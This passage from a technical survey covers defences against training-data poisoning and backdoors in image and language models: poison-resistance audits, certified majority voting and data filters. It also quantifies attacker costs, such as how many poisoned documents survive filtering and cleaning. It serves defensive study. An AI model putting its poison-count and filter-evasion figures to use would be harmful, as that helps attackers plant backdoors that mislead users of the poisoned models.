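where ∇ₓL measures how quickly the loss changes as the picture changes and κ sets the strength of the penalty. This is a close relative of adversarial training. If the permitted change has length ε, the worst it can do to the loss is approximately ε‖∇ₓL‖. For a simplified model of very wide networks, Granziol proves that the penalty weakens the poison and that a larger κ always makes the model fit its training data less well. This agrees with the earlier finding of Manoj and Blum that backdoors live in a model's spare capacity. In his experiments on real networks, the usual practice of randomly cropping and flipping the pictures also helped, but only in combination with the penalty.

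An attacker who expects adversarial training can prepare for it. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) describes a backdoor called Grond whose trigger is itself a kind of adversarial perturbation. Adversarial training made CIFAR-10 models with three architectures much more resistant to evasion but did not reduce Grond's success. Natural backdoors can also remain after adversarial training. Tao and colleagues examined five adversarially trained ImageNet models and still found a small enough patch in four of them. The exception was the most heavily protected model, whose accuracy was 56% instead of the usual 76%.

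Adversarial training also changes which other defences work. Weng and colleagues tested two methods that search the training data for poison. On CIFAR-10, one of them found 82% of the poisoned pictures under normal training and 50% under adversarial training. A method that makes a finished model unlearn its triggers worked better under adversarial training, leaving a complex trigger with a 1% success rate instead of 39%. But the poisoned pictures had wrong labels under normal training and correct labels under adversarial training, so the labels may have caused part of both differences. A developer who adopts adversarial training should then remeasure the success of planted test backdoors, with both correct and wrong labels.

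Ordinary adversarial training for language models searches for prompts that produce bad behaviour and trains the model to answer them well. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) cites evidence that this can strengthen a backdoor of the kind studied in *Sleeper Agents*. The paper's own method changes the model's internal activations instead of the prompt, pushing the model towards a particular kind of bad behaviour while training it to behave well anyway. This removed backdoors without the researchers supplying the trigger, though they still had to choose which behaviour to train against.

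## Measuring and raising a pipeline's resistance before the real training run

Published poison counts come from other people's data, models and settings, so they give a developer only a rough idea of how much poison their own pipeline can tolerate. The developer can measure this by planting a harmless backdoor in a copy of the training data and counting how many poisoned examples it needs. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov turned this idea into a procedure for engineers who are not security specialists, called Mithridates after a king of Pontus who reputedly took small doses of poison to build up immunity.

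### The audit step by step

The developer starts with their usual settings and holds some examples back for testing. They generate a random pattern that covers 5% of an input and choose a label to go with it. For a text classifier, the pattern is a run of rare tokens. Some random patterns work as adversarial patches, so the developer first checks whether a model trained without the pattern already gives the chosen label when the pattern is present. If it does, they generate another pattern.

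Next, they put the pattern on a small random share p of the training examples, change the labels of those examples to the chosen one, and train a model. They repeat this with larger and larger shares. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained 27 models this way, with p rising exponentially from 0.001% to 1%. For each model, they put the pattern on all the held-back examples and measured the success rate A(p), which is how often the model gave the chosen label.

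Plotted against p, the success rate stays low at first, climbs quickly and then levels off. The resistance point is the poisoning rate at which the curve stops getting steeper. In practice, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov use the rate at which success is halfway between its lowest and highest values:

A(p) ≈ ½ (A_min + A_max)

On CIFAR-10, the resistance point was 0.006%, and 0.006% of 50,000 is 3 images.

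The backdoor already works about half the time at the resistance point, so a developer should not treat that point as a safe amount of poison. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov themselves count an attack as successful if it has any non-trivial success rate, since a self-driving car that goes wrong only occasionally is still dangerous. A stricter developer can use the same curve to find where the success rate first rises above the clean model's level. When the result is as small as three images, it also depends on which images were used, so runs near the resistance point are worth repeating with different images and random seeds.

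The audit measures how the pipeline would respond to poison, but it does not show whether the data already contain any. Its result is useful when combined with a list of who can write to the data. If three poisoned images are enough for an attack and any user can upload a hundred, the developer can set a quota for each contributor or take more data from trusted sources. Attackers can get around quotas by opening more accounts, but this takes time and money.

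Poison already in the data should not distort the measurement much, because a model can learn several backdoors at once, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov saw no interference between different triggers.

### Why the audit uses an easy task

Nobody can test a pipeline against every possible backdoor, so Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov chose a task that should be easier to learn than any backdoor worth planting. Its trigger is a large, fixed pattern that always comes with the same label. A real attacker usually wants something more, such as a smaller trigger, labels that look correct, or a trigger that works anywhere in the picture. Each of these makes the backdoor harder to learn, so it should take more poisoned data. An attacker could make the task even easier with a larger trigger, but would then have little reason to poison the data.

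The reasoning held for the four other backdoors they tried on CIFAR-10, although they had strengthened each one to need less poison. The number of poisoned images needed ranged from 9, for a clean-label attack, to 128, for a trigger that changed size and position.

Four examples do not prove a lower bound, and an attacker could get below it in at least two ways. One is to choose a trigger the model already tends to respond to. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov exclude triggers derived from adversarial examples or from features the model has learned, but a patch that already fools a clean model 40% of the time may need less poison than a random pattern. The other is to select the most effective poisoned examples, as Muhamed and colleagues did. The audit picks them at random.

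The audit also relies on the success rate rising with the share of poison. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where the rate rises and then falls. They told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt contained the name, and never if it didn't.

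They explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned examples, the name and the number task always appear together, so the model can't learn from those examples alone which of the two should trigger German. Clean examples of the same task without the name teach it that the task alone should not. The effect also appeared in a small classifier of handwritten digits. With 500 marked and mislabelled digits, the backdoor worked on 9.8% of marked test digits from other classes. Adding 9,000 unmarked, correctly labelled versions of the same digits raised this to 60.5%.

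An audit that uses only a small sample of the clean data to save time could therefore make the pipeline look more resistant than it is. The midpoint rule also needs care, because Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's formula takes the success rate on a fully poisoned dataset as the maximum. In the German experiment with the dataset fixed at 30,000 examples, that success rate was 0%, while the peak was 58.7%, at a poisoning rate of 30%. Few outsiders could poison that much of a dataset, so the drop in success at higher poisoning rates matters less in practice than the amount and kind of clean data in the test.

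### Searching for more resistant settings

The same data can be easier or harder to poison depending on training settings such as the learning rate, the batch size and the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights). Another such setting is regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting small groups of unusual examples. Simple forms include limiting the size of each update, adding random noise to it, and scrambling some of the labels.

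Engineers already search for the settings that give the best accuracy. Mithridates adds resistance as a second goal. The developer poisons a copy of the data at twice the measured resistance point, trains many models with different settings, and looks for one that is accurate but has not learned the easy task. If the search software accepts only one goal, the developer can maximise

α × (accuracy) − (1 − α) × (success of the easy task).

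The developer chooses the weight α based on how much accuracy they would give up. A developer willing to lose 3 percentage points of accuracy to reduce the easy task's success from 100% to 0% would set α = 100 / (3 + 100) ≈ 0.97.

On CIFAR-10, the search raised the resistance point from 0.006% to 0.032%, or from 3 images to 16. Accuracy fell from 89.3% to 86.5%, so the model made about a quarter more mistakes. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov then checked the new settings against the other backdoors.

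| Backdoor (CIFAR-10) | Usual settings | Resistant settings | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task, pattern covering 5% | 0.006% (3 images) | 0.032% (16) | 5.3 times |
| Clean-label | 0.018% (9) | 0.066% (33) | 3.7 times |
| Trigger whose label depends on the true class | 0.053% (about 27) | 0.143% (about 72) | 2.7 times |
| Single pixel | 0.194% (97) | 0.588% (294) | 3.0 times |
| Trigger that changes size and position | 0.256% (128) | 0.776% (388) | 3.0 times |

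The easy task still needed the least poison, so the amount it needed remained a lower bound for this group. But the search had optimised against the easy task, and resistance to the others improved less. A developer who measures a fivefold improvement on the easy task can expect roughly a threefold one against a realistic attack.

The developer should record the number of poisoned examples as well as their share, because a smaller share of a larger dataset can still be more examples. The resistance point for ImageNet was 0.004%, lower than for CIFAR-10. But ImageNet has about 1.28 million training pictures, so the attacker had to poison about 51 of them, 17 times as many as on CIFAR-10. The search raised that number to about 128 and reduced accuracy from 57.9% to 54.6%. For a text task with 2,490 training examples, the search raised the number from 10 to 39 and reduced accuracy by 1.3 points.

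Larger gains in resistance greatly reduce accuracy. Raising the CIFAR-10 resistance point about ninefold, to 28 images, reduced accuracy by 14.8 points. Raising it about a hundredfold, to 312 images, left the model with only 46.9% accuracy. Someone who can add 3 images to a scraped dataset can probably add 28, so better settings are an easy extra precaution but a poor substitute for controlling who contributes. Changing the network itself may raise resistance with less loss of accuracy. In a small trial on pictures of clothing, a search that also varied the architecture raised the resistance point almost sevenfold and reduced accuracy by 0.9 points.

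The loss of accuracy also varies by class, because a setting that stops the model from learning from a few poisoned pictures can stop it from learning from a few genuine ones. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed 90% of the cats from CIFAR-10, leaving 500, the resistant settings reduced accuracy on cats. Average accuracy can hide this, so a developer should compare the old and new settings class by class. They can collect more examples of the rare classes or make accuracy on those classes a third goal of the search.

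The procedure took 513 training runs: 99 to find good ordinary settings, 27 for the first audit, 360 for the second search and 27 for the final audit. Each CIFAR-10 model took 8 to 10 minutes to train, so all the runs would take under ten hours on the researchers' nine GPUs. An audit without a search takes about four hours on one GPU. On ImageNet, where a run took nearly three hours, the same audit would take about three days.

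### Certified training by majority vote

An audit can miss an attack that nobody thought to test. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated limit can change a particular answer. The best-known certification method is Deep Partition Aggregation (Levine and Feizi, 2020).

The developer divides the training data into k separate parts and trains one model on each. A hash of each example determines which part it goes into, so an attacker who adds examples cannot change where other people's examples go. Training must use a fixed random seed and a fixed order so that the same part always produces the same model. The developer classifies a picture by running all k models on it and taking the most common prediction.

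Suppose 250 models vote on a photograph of a horse, with 180 votes for "horse", 40 for "dog" and 30 for other classes. A poisoned example that the attacker adds ends up in one part and can affect only one model. At worst, it changes that model's vote from "horse" to "dog", which narrows the gap by two. After 69 poisoned examples the vote is at worst 111 to 109, and "horse" still wins. A 70th could produce a tie. In general, the number of added examples that the answer is certain to survive is

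r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. Here, (180 − 40 − 1) / 2 = 69.5, which gives 69. Deleting an example counts the same as adding one. Altering an example counts as two changes, because the old version leaves one part and the new version may enter another, so the same vote is certain to survive only 34 alterations.

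Real votes on CIFAR-10 are much closer. With 250 models, each trained on only about 200 pictures, the models were right 35% of the time on average, and their combined vote was right 55.7% of the time. Levine and Feizi could guarantee a correct answer against 5 changes for half of the test pictures. With 50 models, accuracy was 70.2%, and they could guarantee a correct answer against 9 changes for half of the pictures. Handwritten digits are easier to learn from a few examples, so 1,200 models kept an accuracy of 95.9%, and the guarantee for half of the pictures held against 448 changes.

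The method works much better if the attacker can change only labels, as a dishonest contractor might, because each model can then learn general features from all the pictures and use labels only from its own part of the data. With 250 models, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.3%, and predictions for half of the test pictures were guaranteed to withstand up to 124 false labels.

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested the method on a reduced-size version of ImageNet. They recommend estimating how many examples a model needs for acceptable accuracy, which a developer can do with little compute by training single models on small samples. Dividing the size of the dataset by that number gives roughly how many parts the data can support. The ImageNet data could not support many parts, and accuracy fell from 52.5% for one model to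 18.3% for a vote of 16.

The vote often protected against far more poison than the certificate guaranteed. With 16 models, the certificate can cover at most 8 poisoned examples. Yet when Wang and Feizi poisoned 1,281 pictures with a single-pixel trigger, the attack succeeded 67.4% of the time against one model and 0.35% of the time against the vote. Each of the 16 models was trained on only about 80 poisoned pictures, too few to learn such a faint trigger. With a 16-by-16-pixel square as the trigger, poisoning just 128 pictures made the attack succeed 83.5% of the time against the same vote.

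Better voting methods may bring moderate improvements. But *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient models is already within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee.

### Triggers that the certificate does not cover

A certificate applies to one input, and a horse with a red square on it is a different input from the same horse without one. The guarantee of 69 in the example therefore doesn't cover the marked picture, which has its own vote. If the square makes the models less certain and the vote is 100 to 90, the guarantee for that picture is only 4.

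The square may also fool models that never saw any poison. Suppose 250 cleanly trained models vote on the marked horse and "dog" wins by 120 to 60. Since "dog" wins ties with "horse", t is now 0 and the formula gives 30, but this only guarantees that 30 poisoned examples could not correct the mistake. Wang and Feizi state that the method protects against backdoors only if the trigger would fail without poisoning. The evidence on natural backdoors in clean models shows that this assumption is often false for patches. A developer who wants to rely on certificates should therefore also test the voting models with evasion attacks.

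The vote is still useful after deployment because the developer can calculate r for every input, including one with an unknown trigger. The system could send inputs with a close vote to a person. This would catch a backdoor that had affected just enough models to win the vote, but not a natural weakness that most of the models share.

Each model must also be unaffected by poison outside its own part. If the models all start from the same backdoored checkpoint, they can all vote for the attacker's answer, and the certificate will still be large.

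### Control of training and the cost for language models

Cinà and colleagues classify defences by whether the defender needs access to the training data, a separate clean set of examples, control of the training procedure, or control of the model's weights. The audit mainly needs access to the training data, while the other steps need more. Because the developer changes only the data and trains as usual, the audit can run on an outside service that hides its training code.

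| Step | What the developer must control | Fine-tuning a language model | Pretraining a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | The training data | Affordable | Affordable on small models, or as part of a shared run |
| Search for resistant settings | The data and the settings | Affordable for smaller models | Hundreds of runs, so rarely affordable |
| Certified vote | The division of the data, the randomness of training and the way the models answer | Cheap to train for small models, slow to use | Impractical |

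For fine-tuning, the developer can replace the visual pattern with a rare phrase and the label with a harmless, easily recognised behaviour. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar controlled test, in which researchers added undesirable traits to the supervised fine-tuning and preference data for Llama-3.1-8B. Mild poisoning was enough to teach the model each trait. The researchers then tested whether changes to training could bring the model back to normal. These traits had no trigger, but a developer could compare training settings in the same way with a planted backdoor.

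Pretraining a large model 27 times for an audit is too expensive. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, shared the cost of pretraining by running ten unrelated experiments in one training run. They trained models with up to 2.7 billion weights on 210 billion tokens, of which the experiments changed 1.8%. One experiment planted backdoors using about 0.1% of the tokens and reproduced earlier results, including a trigger that made the model reveal its prompt. On questions unrelated to the experiments, a 1.5-billion-weight model scored 55.2%, compared with 55.5% for a model trained without them.

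A developer could use such a run to plant several test backdoors, each with a different number of documents, and get several points of the curve from one model. But learning one backdoor could make the next one easier to learn. Bordt and Pawelczyk warn about experiments that target similar behaviours. To check whether experiments affect each other, they briefly continue training a partly trained model on the data of one experiment and measure whether the outcomes of the others change. They found no such effect in their own set of experiments.

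The Apertus team put test poison into the real pretraining run of its open language model. *Apertus* (2025) reports that they included 50 short conversations, twice each, to study whether the planted behaviours persist through ordinary post-training. They chose harmless behaviours that later training could easily overwrite, a sensible precaution for a model the public will use.

Results from small models are hard to extrapolate to larger ones. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) tested two backdoors, one producing gibberish and one switching language, on models of four sizes. The relation between the amount of poison and the damage changed with model size and during training. An audit that uses a small model or stops early can therefore give the wrong figure for the full run. Such an audit is probably more reliable for comparing two versions of a pipeline than for setting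 a safe number of poisoned documents.

Certificates also exist for language models, though so far only for post-training. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) divided 50,000 examples of an agent calling software tools into 500 parts of 100. They used each part to fine-tune a separate copy of a model with about a billion weights, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. Training and deploying all 500 copies took under two hours on one graphics processor.

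Because text can vary in countless harmless ways, they also changed the certificate to measure how much poison an attacker needs to produce a particular harmful output. In the vote of 180 to 40, about 70 poisoned examples could change the winner, but it would take about 90 to make an answer with no votes win. For the median tool call, an attacker would have had to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to turn it into a different valid call. The certificate applies to the model's choice whether or not it is correct, and the models chose the correct tool only 67% of the time.

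An answer took 150 seconds on one processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model, because all 500 models had to vote. Running them in parallel would remove the delay, but the hardware would be too expensive for most products. Training only the last three layers made answers about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 examples.

Guarantees for longer text were weaker. With preference data split into 20 parts, plain voting could guarantee on average only the first six or so tokens of an answer against one poisoned example, and less than one token against nine. Voting did much better against an actual attack that poisoned 10% of the preference data, reducing the highest success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%. Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors among the problems that remain open. Their certificates also do not cover poison in the pretraining data,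 which would reach all the models through their common starting weights.

Extending the vote to pretraining would require a separate model for each part of the web text. Dividing 10 trillion tokens among 250 models would leave 40 billion for each, enough for a model with only about 2 billion weights by the usual rule of 20 tokens per weight. Even if all 250 models agreed on every answer, the vote would be guaranteed to withstand at most 125 poisoned documents, half the number used to plant the gibberish backdoor.

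## Searching the training data for poisoned examples

A developer who has measured a pipeline's resistance point can try to bring the amount of poison in the real data below it. Developers can read every example only in small datasets, and even a careful reader can miss clean-label poison. Researchers have therefore built filters that score each training example, so the developer can remove the most suspicious ones before the final training run. A filter's recall is the share of poisoned examples it removes, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean examples it removes.

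According to *BhashaGuard* (2026), a study of Hindi language models, the developer usually has the suspect data and a model trained on them, but no separate set of examples known to be clean. A filter must therefore rely on some assumption about how poisoned examples differ from the rest.

### Outliers in a network's internal representations

The first widely used filters compare the representations that a trained network computes for different examples. In an image classifier, a picture's representation is the list of numbers from which the last layer computes the class probabilities. The network classifies a stamped horse labelled "dog" by its stamp and a real dog by its appearance, so their representations should differ even though both get the answer "dog".

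The developer checks one label at a time. If an attacker stamps 500 CIFAR-10 pictures of all kinds and labels them "dog", that label covers those 500 pictures and 4,950 ordinary dogs. The poison is 1% of the dataset but 9% of this class, so it is easier to find within the class.

Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Mądry published the method called spectral signatures in 2018. It computes the average representation r̄ of the class and the direction v in which the representations vary most. Each picture x then gets the score

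((r(x) − r̄) · v)²

If the stamped pictures form a separate group, v points roughly from one group to the other. The average lies close to the ordinary dogs because there are ten times as many of them. If we ignore the variation within each group, a stamped picture is about ten times as far from the average as an ordinary dog, and its score is about 98 times as high. The developer removes the pictures with the highest scores and retrains. The method fails if the poison makes up half of the class, because the average then lies midway between the groups and both get the same score.

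Activation clustering, which Bryant Chen, Wilka Carvalho and colleagues published the same year, splits each class into two groups of similar representations and treats an unusually small group as suspect. SPECTRE, from 2021, improves on spectral signatures by using estimates of the average and spread that a minority of poisoned examples cannot distort much. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) still describes searching for outliers as a common defence.

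All three methods rely on clean and poisoned examples being separate in the network's representations. According to Khaddaj and colleagues, such filters work against many attacks, but an attacker who expects one can design poison whose representations mix with the clean ones.

### Examples that the model learns unusually fast

Anti-backdoor learning, a method from 2021, relies on the tendency of models to learn simple rules first. The rule "a red square means dog" is much simpler than any rule that distinguishes real dogs from real horses, so the loss on stamped pictures starts high but soon falls below the loss on most ordinary ones. The method pauses training early and sets aside a small share of the examples with the lowest loss. Later, it trains the model to get those examples wrong, which breaks the link between the trigger and the label. A sample of the poisoned examples is enough to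 teach the model to ignore the trigger, so the method doesn't need to find them all.

The filter relies on the trigger being easier to learn than the legitimate patterns in the data. A trigger that is faint or appears in only a handful of examples may not be. The filter can also wrongly flag clean examples that are very easy to learn, such as near-copies of one another.

Recent evidence from language models supports the basic observation. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) studied an attacker who offers training data that raise a model's score on a standard test. A filter that removes high-loss examples found few of the poisoned ones. The paper measured the filter by the chance that a random poisoned example has a higher loss than a random clean one, where guessing would give 0.5. On three datasets, this chance was 0.029, 0.000 and 0.000 after two passes through the data,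 so the poisoned examples almost always had the lower loss.

A filter that removed low-loss examples would have separated the poisoned examples from the clean ones almost perfectly. But the developer has to choose whether to remove low-loss or high-loss examples without knowing which are poisoned, and the same poisoned examples could have a high loss earlier in training.

### Groups of examples that do not help each other

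Charles Jin, Melinda Sun and Martin Rinard (2021) compared groups of examples by what a model learns from them. Training on some ordinary pictures makes a model better at classifying other ordinary pictures. Training on stamped pictures teaches it about the square, which helps with other stamped pictures but not with ordinary ones. If C is the clean part of the training set, P the poisoned part and C′ a set of fresh clean pictures, the method assumes that

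Perf(C ∪ P → C′) ≤ Perf(C → C′)

or in words, that the poison does not improve accuracy on clean data. The algorithm trains a model, keeps the examples that the model fits best, retrains on those and repeats, so that the remaining group becomes smaller and more uniform. After finding several groups this way, it compares them to decide which belong together and should stay in the training set.

Khaddaj and colleagues point out that clean-label poison can violate this assumption, because an image of a real dog with a square in the corner can still help the model recognise other dogs.

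### Why a filter cannot do without assumptions

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no filter can recognise triggers in general. Statisticians can remove planted values from data when they know how clean data are distributed, for instance that people's heights roughly follow a bell curve, but nobody has a comparable description of photographs.

An attacker could plant a backdoor by adding hats to cat pictures in the training data. If cat owners had instead put the same hats on their cats and posted the pictures themselves, the training data could be identical, and a model trained on it would respond to hats in the same way. The two cases would differ only in who made the pictures and why, which a program cannot work out from the pictures alone. Natural backdoors show that a feature can also act as a trigger without any attacker.

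A developer can therefore only choose which assumption to rely on, and each fails in some cases. Some defences assume that the trigger is small, but an attacker can use a large one, such as a hat. The certified vote of Levine and Feizi assumes that the features a model needs for good accuracy appear in more examples than the attacker can poison, but Khaddaj and colleagues note that many useful features appear in only a few examples.

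### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption that is harder for an attacker to get around, namely that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. A feature is anything that is either present in a picture or absent from it, such as cat ears, grass or a red square. As before, g(k) is the model's average output on examples with the feature when k training examples contain it. The strength of the feature is the effect of one more such example:

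s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

If p training examples contain the trigger, its strengths add up to the total effect of the poison:

s(0) + s(1) + … + s(p − 1) = g(p) − g(0)

A successful backdoor has a large total effect, so its strength must be large for at least some values of k. If 500 stamped pictures raise the attack success rate from 1% to 95%, each adds about 0.19 percentage points on average. Adding 500 pictures that contain grass would change the model's answers much less.

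The formal assumption is that, at some chosen fraction of p, the trigger is stronger by a fixed margin than every other feature that appears in p examples. If this assumption is false, some other feature would make a better trigger, and Khaddaj and colleagues see no reason why a defence should then flag the weaker one that the attacker used. The developer may still want to flag it, because a backdoor that works only occasionally can be enough for an attacker. A legitimate feature can also be very strong. Khaddaj and colleagues give the example of a rare dog breed, where each additional picture quickly improves accuracy on that breed. A filter based on strength could remove those pictures.

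To find the strongest feature without knowing what it is, they use datamodels, an earlier technique for predicting how a model's output depends on its training set. As in their red-square experiment, they train 100,000 models on random halves of the data. From the results, they estimate a weight w(z, i) for every pair of pictures, which measures how much including picture i raises the output on picture z. For any group of pictures, the strength of the feature they share is then approximately

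(average weight of the group's members on one another) − (average weight of all other pictures on the members)

Stamped pictures raise each other's output, so they should form the group with the highest value. Finding that group exactly is too slow, as a commercial solver took several days on even a simplified version of the problem. The developer also doesn't know how large the group is, so Khaddaj and colleagues try several sizes. For each size, the program starts from a random group and swaps pictures in and out until the value stops improving. It does this 1,000 times. A picture scores highly if it often ends up in the final group, with smaller groups counting for more. The developer removes the highest-scoring 10% of pictures and retrains.

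The table shows accuracy against the true labels when every test picture carries the trigger. Without poison it would be about 86%.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | No filter | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Jin and colleagues | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, 1.5% poison (first attack) | 20% | 20% | 31% | 86% | 85% |
| Wrong labels, 1.5% poison (second attack) | 50% | 49% | 78% | 86% | 84% |
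| Wrong labels, 5% poison (first attack) | 13% | 13% | 14% | 86% | 83% |
| Wrong labels, 5% poison (second attack) | 11% | 11% | 13% | 85% | 84% |
| Correct labels, altered pictures, 1.5% | 76% | 83% | 85% | 86% | 84% |
| Correct labels, altered pictures, 5% | 42% | 51% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| Correct labels, unaltered pictures, 5% | 72% | 73% | 83% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct labels, unaltered pictures, 10% | 52% | 57% | 72% | 71% | 85% |

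Activation clustering had almost no effect on wrongly labelled poison. Jin and colleagues' method did slightly better than the strongest-feature method on the first six attacks but failed on the last, where correctly labelled poison made up 10% of the data. Only the strongest-feature method worked against all eight attacks. It lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points, partly because it removed many of them from the training data. When 750 pictures were poisoned, removing 10% of the dataset meant discarding at least 4,250 clean ones.

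The method at first failed against one attack that poisoned 5% of the data. A random half of that dataset contained so many stamped pictures that the backdoor already worked fully, so adding another made no difference and its measured strength was close to zero. Training on random 30% samples solved the problem, and the researchers then removed 20% of the pictures instead of 10%. They could diagnose the failure because they knew which pictures were poisoned. A developer without that information would have to try several sample sizes and wouldn't know which result to trust.

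It is feasible to train 100,000 models on small images, but not 100,000 large language models, so these results are mainly useful for understanding the assumptions behind a filter.

### Filters for fine-tuning text

Early text filters looked for awkward wording, since a rare string in the middle of a sentence raises the sentence's perplexity. In the benchmark experiments, however, poisoned inputs had lower perplexity than clean ones on all three datasets. With the false-positive rate below 5%, a perplexity filter found 2.8% of the poisoned examples on one dataset and none on the other two.

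The best recent results for fine-tuning data come from Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*. Their filter scores each example by the change it would make to the model. For one example, it computes the gradient of the loss for the model's output layer, which is a large table of numbers showing how training on that example would adjust each weight. The filter breaks a part of this table down into simple patterns and measures the size of the 16 largest, σ₁ to σ₁₆. With pⱼ = σⱼ / (σ₁ + … + σ₁₆), the score is

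H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16

The score is 0 if one pattern accounts for the whole change and 1 if all 16 patterns are equally large. Four equal patterns would give 0.5. Zhao and colleagues expect clean examples to reinforce a few patterns the model already has. A poisoned example has to teach both the normal task and the response to the trigger, which should spread the change over more patterns. The program plots the scores of the whole dataset, looks for a gap between a low group and a high group, and removes every example above the gap. If there is no clear gap, it uses a fixed threshold of 0.7.

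The tests of the GradSentry filter used Llama-2-7B and four question-answering datasets of 3,401 to 5,000 examples, each combined with four kinds of trigger. With 10% of the examples poisoned, the attack succeeded between 50% and 99.5% of the time without a filter. GradSentry removed every poisoned example in all 16 combinations, and the attack success rate fell to 0%. Average recall was also 100% at every other poisoning rate tested, from 1% to 90%.

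GradSentry also removes relatively little clean data. On datasets with no poison, it kept 97.2% of the examples on average, compared with 79.4% and 73.4% for two filters that sort examples into groups. A filter built on the assumption that some group is suspicious can flag one even when all the data is clean. GradSentry did worst on a dataset of web questions, where it removed about a tenth of the clean examples.

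The developer did not need to find every poisoned example. On the web questions, one of the competing filters missed over a tenth of them, and the attack success rate still fell to 0%, presumably because too few remained to implant the backdoor.

However, in all these tests the attacker's output was the same sentence fragment, an instruction to click on a malicious link. Zhao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the filter and mixed the same fragment with more of the correct answer, and recall stayed at 100%. A backdoor whose output looks like a normal answer might produce gradients much more like those of clean examples.

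They have not tested the filter on pretraining data either. The filter takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, so one processor would need between 36 and 90 days to check 155 million documents, and probably longer because web documents are longer than these questions. A large developer could divide this work among many processors, so the open question is whether the filter would work on pretraining data.

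### A filter for 155 million documents

The numbers look very different for a pretraining corpus, where poison is extremely rare. Take the 260 billion tokens on which Souly and colleagues trained their largest model. At 1,680 tokens per document, the length of their poisoned ones, this is about 155 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned. Suppose a filter has a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It then removes

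- 0.99 × 250 ≈ 248 poisoned documents, and
- 0.001 × 155,000,000 = 155,000 clean documents.

Only one in about 626 removed documents is poisoned, a precision of 0.16%. Checking each removed document for one minute would take almost 2,600 hours. The filter is therefore a poor way to prove that an attack took place or to find the attacker.

Removing the 155,000 documents is still a good way to protect the model. The developer loses 0.1% of the data, and two or three poisoned documents remain, far fewer than the 250 that were enough to create a backdoor or even the 100 that failed. The loss may matter more if the removed documents are mostly of one unusual kind, such as text in a minority language, so the developer should look at a sample of them.

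An attacker can respond to a filter by planting more poisoned documents. If the filter has recall R, the attacker needs about m / (1 − R) poisoned documents in the corpus for m to survive. The table shows this number for m = 250.

| Recall of the filter | Poisoned documents needed | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 250 | 0.00016% |
| 90% | 2,500 | 0.0016% |
| 99% | 25,000 | 0.016% |
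| 99.9% | 250,000 | 0.16% |

By one estimate, an attacker could have controlled 0.27% of a pretraining dataset through Wikipedia, which is more than even the last figure. The filter makes the attack take a hundred or a thousand times as much work, which would stop a prankster but perhaps not a well-funded group.

The attacker also has to get past the ordinary cleaning that developers do to improve quality. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much text planted in website comments would survive it. They simulated the comments on saved copies of web pages, so no real site received any. Of about 182,000 pages, 3.4% had a comment section. The software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments passed the filters for format, language and quality.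 The overall chance is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

An attacker who tried pages without first checking for a comment section would therefore need around 190,000 attempts to get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus, and about 19 million if the developer added a poison filter with 99% recall. These figures are probably too low for a gibberish backdoor. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them contain much less poison than the 250 long documents that Souly and colleagues used.

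Ordinary cleaning gives little protection against poison. It discards almost 95% of the poisoned pages, but it also discards 92.8% of pages with their original comments, so the poisoning rate stays about the same. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that this removed poison meant to produce gibberish, but kept about two-thirds of the false claims that the attacker wanted the model to learn.

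These calculations assume that a filter catches 99% of poisoned examples, which nobody has shown on pretraining data. Hu and colleagues argue that filters would need near-perfect recall against their agent backdoor. By their own figures, 99% might be enough against the rare-string trigger, because it would reduce a poisoning rate of 0.1% to 0.001%, and that backdoor barely worked at rates just above and below 0.001%. They have no comparable figures for the more dangerous natural trigger.

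### Poison that looks like ordinary data

A filter's measured recall also depends on the poison the developer tests it on. Filters can search for rare strings, copies of chat transcripts or openly harmful text. But the prose documents that worked best for Hu and colleagues read like ordinary technical writing, such as a note about a routine software fix. Those that used a file path as the trigger contained no unusual string.

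Fine-tuning data can be just as hard to screen. *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2026) tested three filters on 2,000 poisoned conversations that steer the user towards the attacker's goal. Two sets of word-based rules removed none of them. A safety model, applied to each reply along with the preceding conversation, removed 0.4% to 0.6%. It screened for unsafe replies, and a reply that nudges a customer towards one product is not unsafe by its criteria.

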